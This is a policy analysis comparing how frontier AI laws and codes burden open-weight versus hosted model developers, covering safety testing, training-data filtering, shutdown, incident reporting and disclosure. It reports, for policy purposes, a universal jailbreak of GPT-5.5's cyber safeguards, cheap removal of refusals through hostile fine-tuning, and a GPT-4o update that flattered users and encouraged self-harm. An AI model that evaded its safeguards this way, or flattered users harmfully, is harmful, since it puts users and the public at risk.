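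Testing a hosted model with its safeguards on is fair only if the tester also tries to defeat them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's specialists found a general method that made GPT-5.5 produce prohibited material in response to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. In the worked example, such a method could raise the hosted model's total from 15 tasks to 60. The hosted model would then add as much risk as the open model, but only until its developer fixed the fault.

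### Can safeguards survive publication?

Developers add most of a model's internal safeguards late in training, by teaching it to refuse requests or to suppress what it has learned. Casper and colleagues report that these protections consistently fail under hostile retraining. Designers of more resistant methods often say their methods withstand retraining on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). Casper and colleagues conclude that someone can undo any model's safeguards with enough effort, so the realistic aim is to increase the effort required.

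Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. If a model never learns this material, an attacker has much less to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and AISI, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Some learned from a full set of documents and others from a set without texts related to biological threats. A keyword list first flagged suspect documents, which made up less than 10 percent of the collection. In one version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In another, a small language model reviewed some of them and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

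The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests, but they did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of threat-related biology. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the late-stage safeguards in the comparison could resist. They also kept their protection when the researchers trained them further on harmless text, while the other safeguards quickly weakened under the same training. This matters for open-weight models because businesses routinely adapt them this way.

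However, when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer, it could use the information. A second safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the text may gain little from the model.

The evidence also comes from small models and a test of factual knowledge, which is only one part of making a weapon. By the 6ND formula, training one of these models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the European threshold. The 10,000 steps of hostile training took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost only around $70 at $2 per chip-hour. Suitable training data may be harder to get than computing time, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

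OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had not had its biology data halved. Once neither model refused, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general abilities would predict. Removing half the material in a field may leave enough for a large model to learn it. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes whole areas of science. They consider its value for cybersecurity an open question, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

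A rule that rewarded filtering would favour developers that pretrain their own models, because a company that builds on someone else's weights cannot filter data the model has already learned from. Hosted providers would also lose less by filtering than open-weight developers would. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter its model's training data and then let trusted customers connect the model to a database of the missing material. An open-weight developer would have to withhold the knowledge from legitimate biologists too, or leave it in for everyone.

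The choice of test affects which safeguards developers invest in. A test of the model as released gives refusals the same credit as filtering, even though refusals are much easier to remove. A test that allows for hostile retraining would reward an open-weight developer for choosing filtering, the more durable method.

### Who can examine the model?

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without asking its developer. They can repeat a published test, try others and study how the model works internally. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to the weights, and Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent research on a model near the frontier.

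Outside testing of a closed model depends on the access its developer grants. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 like anyone else, but to measure the full abilities of the American models, it needed versions without filters, which the public cannot get. After AISI defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying that the final version worked. While Kimi K3 was available only as a hosted service, its hosting arrangements limited the tests that AISI and CAISI could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone. Once Moonshot published the weights, any laboratory with enough hardware could run the remaining tests.

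The hardware needed to run a model with 2.8 trillion weights limits who can test it. Open weights also reveal little about the training data, so an outsider may be unable to tell what the developer filtered out. But the weights stay the same, whereas a provider can improve or worsen a hosted model the day after a test.

Releasing a model's weights makes its faults easier for outsiders to find but harder for the developer to fix. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b from people who had already downloaded it, and Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month. A rule that requires independent verification would burden closed developers more, because they would have to open their systems to testers. If a regulator accepts a developer's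 own results instead, open-weight developers get no credit for being easier to check.

### Tying openness to demonstrated safety

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a system of tiers in which test results determine how openly a developer may release a model. Most models could remain free to download. For a frontier model that exceeds a danger threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer could let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as the medical database UK Biobank restricts access to its data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights. Government safety institutes would help define the thresholds and test methods.

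Casper and colleagues discuss a related approach, staged deployment, in which the developer gives limited access to a model before releasing it fully. During this stage, the developer watches for unexpected uses and can improve the safeguards or cancel the full release before it becomes irreversible.

The middle tiers differ in how much control the developer keeps. A sandbox leaves the model in the developer's custody, but if vetted researchers can download a copy, a single leak could make the model permanently public. Restricted access also costs money for vetting, monitoring and computing. An open-weight developer would need many of the systems that an API provider already has, so the proposal would favour companies that can both release weights and host models.

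The main objection is that no open-weight model, even a weak one, could pass a standard that required safeguards to survive any modification, because nobody knows how to build such safeguards. A standard could instead limit what the model can do after hostile modification. Gpt-oss met a standard of that kind in 2025, since its modified versions stayed below OpenAI's High level. But Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach that level if progress continues, and the same limit would then exclude more and more of them. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some models may eventually fit no safe tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them, but they think this may be the safest course.

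In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should not ban open-weight models, because Chinese ones would spread anyway and might be more dangerous. He wants separate safety rules for open-weight models instead. He also proposes that the government promise large payments to American companies whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety. This would help developers pay for durable safeguards, but regulators would still have to decide what to do about a model that fails the criteria.

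Whether a model passes with its safeguards off depends largely on how strong an attacker the standard assumes. The standard could, for example, assume an attacker with a budget of $1 million and limit what the modified model may do. A developer could test for that before release, and a model with well-filtered training data might pass where one protected only by refusals would fail. The regulator would have to leave a margin, because computing gets cheaper and attackers' methods improve after release.

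## Can an open-weight developer carry out process obligations?

An open-weight developer can carry out nearly every usual process obligation before it publishes the weights. After that, it can still look for reports of misuse and publish corrected versions. But it can't watch how people use their own copies, stop a particular person from using one, or take the model back.

### Duties before release

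Writing a safety framework takes about the same effort however a developer releases its model. The EU Code of Practice has the most detailed rules for these frameworks, in a chapter that the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must state what level of risk they accept, which safeguards each level requires and who is responsible for them. They must also review the framework at least once a year.

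With its annual audit, Illinois became the first state to require an outside check, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complies with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The company must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Under the bill as passed by the state Senate, available from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises.

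An open-weight developer can pass this audit as easily as an API provider, because the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. The audit may even be simpler for a company that only publishes weights, because the auditor does not have to inspect a customer-monitoring programme, as it would for an API provider that promised one.

Risk assessment is harder for open-weight developers. Under the Code, a signatory may release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that appear later, tests that underestimated the model and users who get around its safeguards. An API provider can correct some mistakes after release, so it can justify a smaller margin. The Code also requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, and this requirement takes into account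 how the developer releases the model. An open-weight developer therefore needs tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss and may have to keep some models private.

As part of the assessment, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model. This is easier for open-weight developers because publishing the weights can satisfy the requirement, while an API provider has to arrange access specially. Both kinds of developer must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists.

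Protecting weights against theft is equally demanding for open-weight developers and API providers until release. After that, an API provider must keep guarding its weights, while an open-weight developer's duty under the Code ends once it publishes them. The Illinois text similarly covers only "unreleased" weights. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, since a thief could download the better one instead. Each strong open release can therefore free weaker closed models from this duty.

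A developer can thus end its duty to secure the weights by publishing them, even though this also makes them available to the people it was guarding against. If theft by criminals would create an unacceptable risk, publication would too. The Code's acceptance test should prevent such a release. The American state laws require large developers to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but they set no level of risk above which the weights must stay private.

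### Duties after release

An open-weight developer has no server records of what people do with downloaded copies, but the Code does not require them. Its examples of monitoring include collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report faults, and searching public forums, software repositories and known malware. An open-weight developer can do all of this, but it will find only misuse that leaves a public trace. A signatory that also hosts its model must monitor that service, so it has more monitoring to do than one that only publishes weights.

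Customer checks are similarly limited for open-weight models. A company that hosts its model can ask customers for identification, reserve the most dangerous capabilities for vetted users and suspend accounts. An open-weight developer can require identification before a download, but the first person to pass the check can give the weights to anyone.

Incident reporting depends on what a developer knows. Code signatories must report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Their reports must eventually cover the inputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. An API provider may have this information in its records, while an open-weight developer depends on victims, the police or a hosting company to provide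 it.

The Code allows for this by requiring information only to the best of the signatory's knowledge. In Illinois, the 72-hour deadline likewise starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. An open-weight developer can therefore comply fully and have little to report, while an API provider reports more because it can see more of how its model is used. Regulators who compared the number of reports could wrongly conclude that the hosted model was more dangerous.

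The Code requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary to keep its risk acceptable. An open-weight developer can do this only partly, by publishing a corrected version, removing the official download and asking hosting companies to stop running the old one.

| Obligation | API provider | What costs an open-weight developer more | What an open-weight developer cannot do | What hosts and adapters can do |
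|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Writes, follows and updates it | Nothing | – | Write one for their own service |
| Risk assessment | Tests the model with its safeguards and retests after changes | Simulating hostile modification, with a larger safety margin | Test every later modification | Test their own changes |
| Protection of weights | Guards them for as long as it keeps the model | Nothing; the duty ends on release | Keep published weights secret | Guard their own modified versions |
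| Monitoring of use | Scans requests and answers | Searching public sources for signs of misuse | See private use | Monitor their own customers |
| Customer checks | Verifies and suspends accounts | Checking people before they download | Check people who get a copy elsewhere | Verify and suspend accounts |
| Incident reporting | Investigates from its own records | Gathering evidence from outsiders | Recover records of private use | Pass on reports and records |
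| Correction | Updates the model for everyone | Persuading users to install a new version | Replace old copies | Install the correction |
| Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Asking each host to stop | Recall downloaded copies | Stop running the model |

### How California narrowed its shutdown duty

The California Legislature worked through this problem while drafting *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed that year. The 8 April version required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" unless they could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. This meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Read literally, this included a stranger's laptop, so a developer that had published its weights could not comply.

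Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he had not meant that. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he said the provision covered only models in the developer's possession and promised a clarifying amendment. Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, on his blog TheZvi, that he had always read the bill this way.

On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. The amendment also excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. Many open-weight licences fit this description, because anyone who accepts the standard terms can download the model. Without the exclusion, a copy in a large data centre could have remained within the definition.

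The version the California Legislature passed in August was simpler. It required a developer to be able to stop training and to shut down the model and any derivatives under the developer's control. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that the shutdown requirement did not cover open-weight copies outside the developer's control. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours also excluded derivatives controlled by other people.

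Developers had to take reasonable care that neither a model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Their tests had to consider later modifications. Someone who fine-tuned the model became responsible as a new developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation, so the original developer would have had to anticipate almost every hostile modification.

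Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* objected that SB 1047 "requires the impossible from open-source developers". The objection fits the literal April wording but not the shutdown duty in the final bill. A developer could meet the duty of reasonable care by testing a hostile version of its model and finding little danger, but it could not know how much danger a court would later call unreasonable. The bill reduced this uncertainty somewhat by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

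California's next bill, SB 53, dropped the shutdown requirement. One version of the bill would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An open-weight developer could have made that disclosure as easily as an API provider. CSIS found no shutdown duty in any of the newer state bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

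### The Code's relief for similar models

The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already considered safe. The signatory does not have to give evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates required for its most capable models. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the signatory need not publish summaries of its framework and model report. The signatory must justify its comparison with the reference model to the EU's AI Office.

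Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a comparison of benchmark results and other characteristics, including the models' internal design. A company usually has this information only for its own models and perhaps for open-weight ones. An incumbent can therefore compare a modest update with its previous model, while a newcomer has no previous model and knows too little about its rivals' hosted models. Published weights could give a newcomer a reference model, which is one way open releases might lower compliance costs for others.

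The relief also favours gradual change. A company that moved from a dense model to a sparse one might lose the relief even if the new model were no more dangerous. Some caution is reasonable, because earlier tests are less informative about an unfamiliar design. The comparison should also account for how each model is released, since a hosted model that is safe because of its filters is a poor reference for a downloadable model released without them.

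### Obligations that assume secret weights

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a June proposal written mainly for the US federal government, assumes more custody than the Code does. It would apply only to large companies, which would publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the risk report. An open-weight developer could meet all of these requirements.

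The security duties suit open-weight developers less well. Developers would have to protect their weights, hire people to test their defences against theft, and watch for competitors distilling their models without permission. They would also have to report any unauthorised removal of the weights as a critical safety incident within 15 days. Under the Illinois text, theft of the weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. An earlier Anthropic proposal contained no security measures, which CSIS found surprising.

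An open-weight developer would have these duties before release, but most would lose their purpose afterwards. Nobody needs to steal published weights, and the developer can't see someone using a downloaded copy to train another model. Monitoring for distillation also protects an API provider's business, so its benefit to a competitor's customers or to the public is less clear than the benefit of protecting a dangerous model from theft.

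Anthropic also suggests that, in extreme cases, the government could require a company to restrict access to a model already in use. This works only if the company still controls the weights. The framework would apply the same standards to equally capable models, but it would assess their risk as deployed, including active safeguards, so a hosted model's filters would count in its favor.

### When the government used Anthropic's custody

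A company that keeps its weights private can also receive orders that an open developer could not carry out. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS reports that on 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, for people who were not US citizens.

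The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the measure effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme, although the executive order signed ten days before the directive explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Neither CSIS nor ARI explains how Anthropic separated citizens from other users, or when the restriction ended.

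The government could block access to these models because they ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, a directive in June could have stopped further official downloads but not the use of existing copies. A government that wants to control access to an open-weight model therefore has to act before the developer releases it.

This is a safety advantage of custody if the government has found a real danger, but a commercial disadvantage either way. A foreign company that had built a product on Fable could suddenly lose access, while one that had downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it. Custody makes it easier to comply with a safety standard, but it also gives some customers a reason to choose an open-weight model instead.

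### Were the rules modelled on closed models?

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that closed-source practice has largely determined the emerging standards. Companies that keep custody of their models can comply more easily with licences, export controls and liability rules. Open developers, it says, face uncertain liability once they pass a legal threshold and have no clear way to comply.

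Some evidence supports this account of where the standards came from. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found 12 companies with published safety policies. Eleven of the policies included protection of model weights, and all 12 included measures against misuse of deployed models. CSIS likewise concludes that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. But Meta, which has published the weights of many models, was among the 12. An open developer also has reason to protect weights before release, since it may test a model and decide not to publish it.

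A control that originated in closed-source practice can still reduce risk. The AI Frontiers commentary itself accepts that open models are easier to misuse, that their original developers see little of how people use them, and that withdrawing them may be impossible. Rules that require monitoring or withdrawal therefore require useful protections that open release gives up, and an exemption would not replace them.

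The criticism is stronger when a rule requires one method even though another would protect people equally well. For example, a requirement to filter every request would exclude an open model even if hostile retraining could not make it dangerous. The Code mostly avoids this problem by offering several methods of monitoring, and its introduction says that alternatives with equal or better safety results deserve consideration. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Mistral AI, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, but not Meta. Mistral's signature suggests that not all open developers consider the Code impossible to follow, but it does not show that a highly dangerous open model could comply.

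The commentary proposes spreading responsibility more widely. Companies that build applications could filter requests, banks could block suspicious payments, security firms could repair software, and suppliers could control the materials for weapons. These measures also work against stolen and foreign models. Anthropic's framework also calls for public investment in defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks. But a laboratory supplier sees only an order for materials, not the months of planning that a model helped with, so outside defences replace only part of what a provider can do.

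Both sides accept some duties before release. The commentary would, if necessary, require developers to get an outside evaluation, share the findings with a government institute and document the decision to publish. An open-weight developer can do all three. The two sides mainly disagree about what should happen when the evaluation finds a serious danger that only continuing control of the model could reduce.

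### Could hosting companies take over the duties?

Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its own servers. That company controls its copy of the model and can see its customers' requests, so legislators could give it the duties that the original developer cannot perform. It would filter requests, check accounts, report incidents, install fixes and stop running a model that proved too dangerous. The same rules could apply to anyone who sells access to a frontier model, whether or not they trained it.

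SB 1047 contained an early version of this idea. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the resources those customers were using. The newer laws omit these requirements. CSIS notes that California's and New York's laws place duties only on developers, and Illinois's law adds duties only for outside auditors.

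The SB 1047 rule would have missed most misuse of open models because its trigger was based on training. It covered clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 chips performing 10^15 each. A customer running a model with 37 billion active weights would have needed to process more than a quadrillion tokens to use 10^26 operations. The attack on AISI's simulated network used tens of millions of tokens. A rule for hosts would need a different trigger, such as selling access to any model that has crossed a capability threshold.

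Even then, it would not cover people who run a model themselves. The larger the model, the fewer people can do so. If each weight takes half a byte of memory, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need 1.4 terabytes, or at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 120 billion weights needs 60 gigabytes and fits on one such chip. Duties on hosts would therefore work better for the largest open models, at least until smaller ones matched their capabilities.

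An attacker could also rent a bare server and install the model on it. The hosting company could check the customer's identity but would not normally see the requests sent to the model. Requiring the company to inspect everything its customers run would take away much of the privacy that draws businesses to open models, and the attacker could still use a host in another country. Sites that distribute weights could remove a dangerous model, but this would not affect copies stored elsewhere.

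Hosts might also respond to heavy duties by offering fewer models. After the GDPR took effect, websites were more likely to drop small technology vendors than large ones. A hosting company responsible for every model it ran might similarly keep those from a few well-known developers and drop the rest. Clear limits on its responsibility would reduce that danger. For example, the rules could require the company to act on its own records and on official warnings, but not to repeat the developer's safety tests.

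## Does mandatory disclosure favour open or closed developers?

A developer can publish information about a model whether or not it controls every copy, so disclosure rules avoid the main problem that monitoring and withdrawal pose for open-weight developers. The American frontier laws require little that open or closed developers would find hard to reveal. Rules on training data affect developers less evenly, because they expose companies that copied text from the web more than companies that licensed it.

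### What a developer may have to reveal

| Information | Who finds it cheap to disclose | Who finds it costly |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developers that already have one | Developers writing their first |
| Test results | Developers with their own evaluation staff | Open-weight developers, if the tests must cover hostile modification |
| Incidents | Open-weight developers, who learn of few | API providers, who see more misuse and so report more |
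| Model design | Open-weight developers, because the download reveals it | API providers that treat it as a trade secret |
| Training data | Developers that licensed their data | Developers that copied it from the web, open or closed |
| Internal capability measurements | Developers that release their best model promptly | Developers that use stronger models in private |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its weights and see how the network fits together, because the software needs that information to run it. An open-weight developer therefore reveals almost nothing new by describing the design, while an API provider that does so may give a rival a useful idea. The weights do not show where the training text came from or which tasks the developer used in reinforcement learning, so an open-weight developer can have as many secrets about its training recipe as a closed one.

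Disclosing test results carries a different risk. A detailed account of how testers defeated a hosted model's safeguards helps attackers until the provider fixes the fault, while a similar account for an open-weight model stays useful to them as long as people keep the old copies.

### What California's SB 53 requires

The table follows the text of SB 53, which requires a transparency report from every frontier developer. The summary at the top of AGORA's copy of the statute, however, mentions these reports only as a duty of large developers.

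| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new or substantially modified model | A report with the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework | The public, by the day of release |
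| Safety framework | Nothing | The framework itself, with a yearly review; any material change and the reason for it within 30 days | The public |
| Risks from using models internally | Nothing | A summary of assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incidents | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing more | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
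| Warnings from safety staff | No retaliation, and a clear notice of employees' rights | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it | The state Attorney General, federal authorities or managers |

All these duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). The later date in the statute, 1 January 2027, applies to state bodies. From then on, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish yearly reports on the incidents and staff warnings they have reviewed.

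The public report can be part of a model card, which most large developers already publish. It does not have to give the model's design, number of weights, training data or training compute, so readers cannot use it to check whether the model passed the 10^26 threshold that made the report compulsory.

The statute requires a new report for each substantial modification to a model. This could mean more reports for API providers, which may change a model every few weeks, than for open-weight developers, which usually publish fewer versions. However, the developer's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial, so an API provider has some control over how often it must report.

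The other detail favours companies that keep strong models to themselves. A developer must publish a report only when it deploys a model to outsiders. If a company uses a model internally for six months before release, it sends the state confidential summaries during that time, and the public sees nothing about the model's risks. A developer that publishes each model as soon as it is ready must report publicly straight away.

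The law's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that omits its basic report breaks the law but does not face that penalty.

### Redaction and trade secrets

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

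Redaction removes most of the danger that disclosure poses to closed developers, because an API provider can publish a framework without the details of its filters. It also lets closed developers withhold more information than open ones, since a company that has published its weights cannot plausibly claim that the model's design is secret. Both kinds of developer can still redact their training methods.

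The company first decides what to redact, and the statute does not require an official to review that decision. The Attorney General would need reason to suspect that a redaction hid a violation. Illinois will at least let an outside auditor see the unredacted text.

Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A company therefore risks less embarrassment by reporting an incident, and a competitor cannot request the report. But customers choosing between an open and a hosted model cannot see it either.

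### New York and Congress

New York's final RAISE Act has much the same disclosure duties as SB 53. Its shorter deadline for incident reports applies equally to open and closed developers. So does its state filing, which covers a large developer's ownership and business, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. New York's law provides for rulemaking, so officials may be able to settle details that California leaves to developers.

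The federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would give auditors more power. Its licensed verifiers would see unredacted material, subject to reasonable security measures, and would judge both whether a large developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the auditors would be private companies working after training, and that no federal agency could veto a release. He also notes that the draft does not address data scraping or copyright. Disclosure divides developers most on this subject.

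Commentators disagree about whether the draft's penalties are heavier than the states'. Zweifel-Keegan says the draft would vastly expand liability, since each day of a violation could cost another $1 million, while he says the state laws cap the total at $1 million to $3 million. But California's text sets its limit per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a state could therefore penalise several violations on the same day, and says the federal version may be less strict.

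The draft has since become a narrower bill. Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, which Trahan cosponsored and which sets duties that vary with a developer's size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Trahan outlined a revised version that would set a federal floor for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk for AI that trains its own successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

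### Europe's documentation and training-data rules

The EU asks for more technical detail than the American states and applies its basic disclosure duties to much smaller models. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough lower limit for a general-purpose model, a thousandth of California's threshold. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model's design, number of weights, training process, data and computation, and give it to the AI Office on request, but does not have to publish it. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.

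An API provider thus reveals its design to officials who must keep it confidential, so its trade secrets remain fairly safe. Many open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties, but their developers must still publish a summary of the training data.

The summary follows a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. A provider names the large public datasets it used and describes the data it collected from websites, including a list of the 10 percent of internet domains from which it took the most content. Small companies may list fewer. For data from rights holders, the provider need only say that it has licensing agreements and what type of content they cover.

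A developer that licensed a newspaper's archive can report the licence without naming the newspaper, but one that copied the same articles from the newspaper's website may have to list the site's domain, which helps the newspaper's lawyers discover the copying. This favours companies that can afford licences, whether their models are open or closed.

Publishing the weights adds some legal risk. A newspaper that finds its domain on the list can download an open-weight model, run it without output filters and test whether it reproduces articles word for word. With a hosted model, the provider can block such output and suspend the newspaper's account. An open developer could therefore be more likely to be sued than a closed developer with an identical summary.

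California has its own training-data law, AB 2013, which took effect on the same day as SB 53. It requires developers to post documentation about their training data for generative AI systems offered to Californians. According to a bill summary by Plural Policy, it covers systems released since January 2022. It has no compute or revenue threshold, so it can apply to a small open-weight developer that SB 53 exempts.

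A stricter proposal, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that this information often does not exist and that nobody could realistically obtain it. The objection is strongest for developers that train on billions of web pages, most of which carry no reliable record of who owns them, whereas a developer that bought its data can consult its contracts. Both could describe their sources broadly, but requiring a list of works could favour licensed data so strongly that the rule would work like a design standard.

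### How open are the open developers?

Companies that publish their models' weights can still withhold other information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclosed about how they built their main models, what the models could do and how people used them.

| Company | Release of the main model | Score |
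|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open-weight | 95 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 32 |
| Meta | Open-weight | 31 |
| Alibaba | Open-weight | 26 |
| Anthropic | Hosted | 46 |
| Google | Hosted | 41 |
| OpenAI | Hosted | 35 |
| xAI | Hosted | 14 |

IBM came first by a wide margin, but the other three open-weight developers in the table averaged about 30, compared with about 41 for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A broad disclosure law would therefore require new work from many open-weight developers too. The index dates from December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it shows what these companies disclosed voluntarily. Several of them have since released new models. The average for all companies fell from 58 to 41 in a year, although the researchers had also added new and harder questions.

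The companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and the use of their models after release. SB 53 doesn't require any of the three in its public report, which helps explain why both open and closed developers can easily accept the law.

### What happened when OpenAI set its own rules

The first public dispute over compliance concerns a closed developer. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, says OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

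OpenAI did publish results under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber abilities at the highest level. According to the Midas Project, that policy does not assess loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the older policy the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements.

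If the allegation is right, OpenAI violated SB 53 by not doing what its own framework promised. Another company could have released a model with the same tests without breaking any rule if its framework had never mentioned tiers. SB 53 thus gives developers a reason to promise little. OpenAI could also drop the tiers now if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

The watchdog could make its comparison only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model reports, and no official was required to compare them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

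The state Attorney General's office was already investigating an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, when it announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

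### Is disclosure neutral because it asks for so little?

SB 53 treats open and closed developers evenly partly because it lets them choose how to test their models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. An open-weight developer can therefore test its model with refusals intact, and an API provider can test with its filters on. A law that required tests of a version modified for misuse, like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, would be more informative but would add costs for open-weight developers.

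ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It says the top three developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. A rule that only requires companies to describe their practices may not change them.

Supporters reply that legislators do not yet know enough to write better rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommended transparency partly to generate evidence for later policy, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that a state may entrench an ineffective rule if it acts too early and may leave the public exposed if it waits. Disclosure lets companies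 design their own precautions while officials collect the information to judge them.

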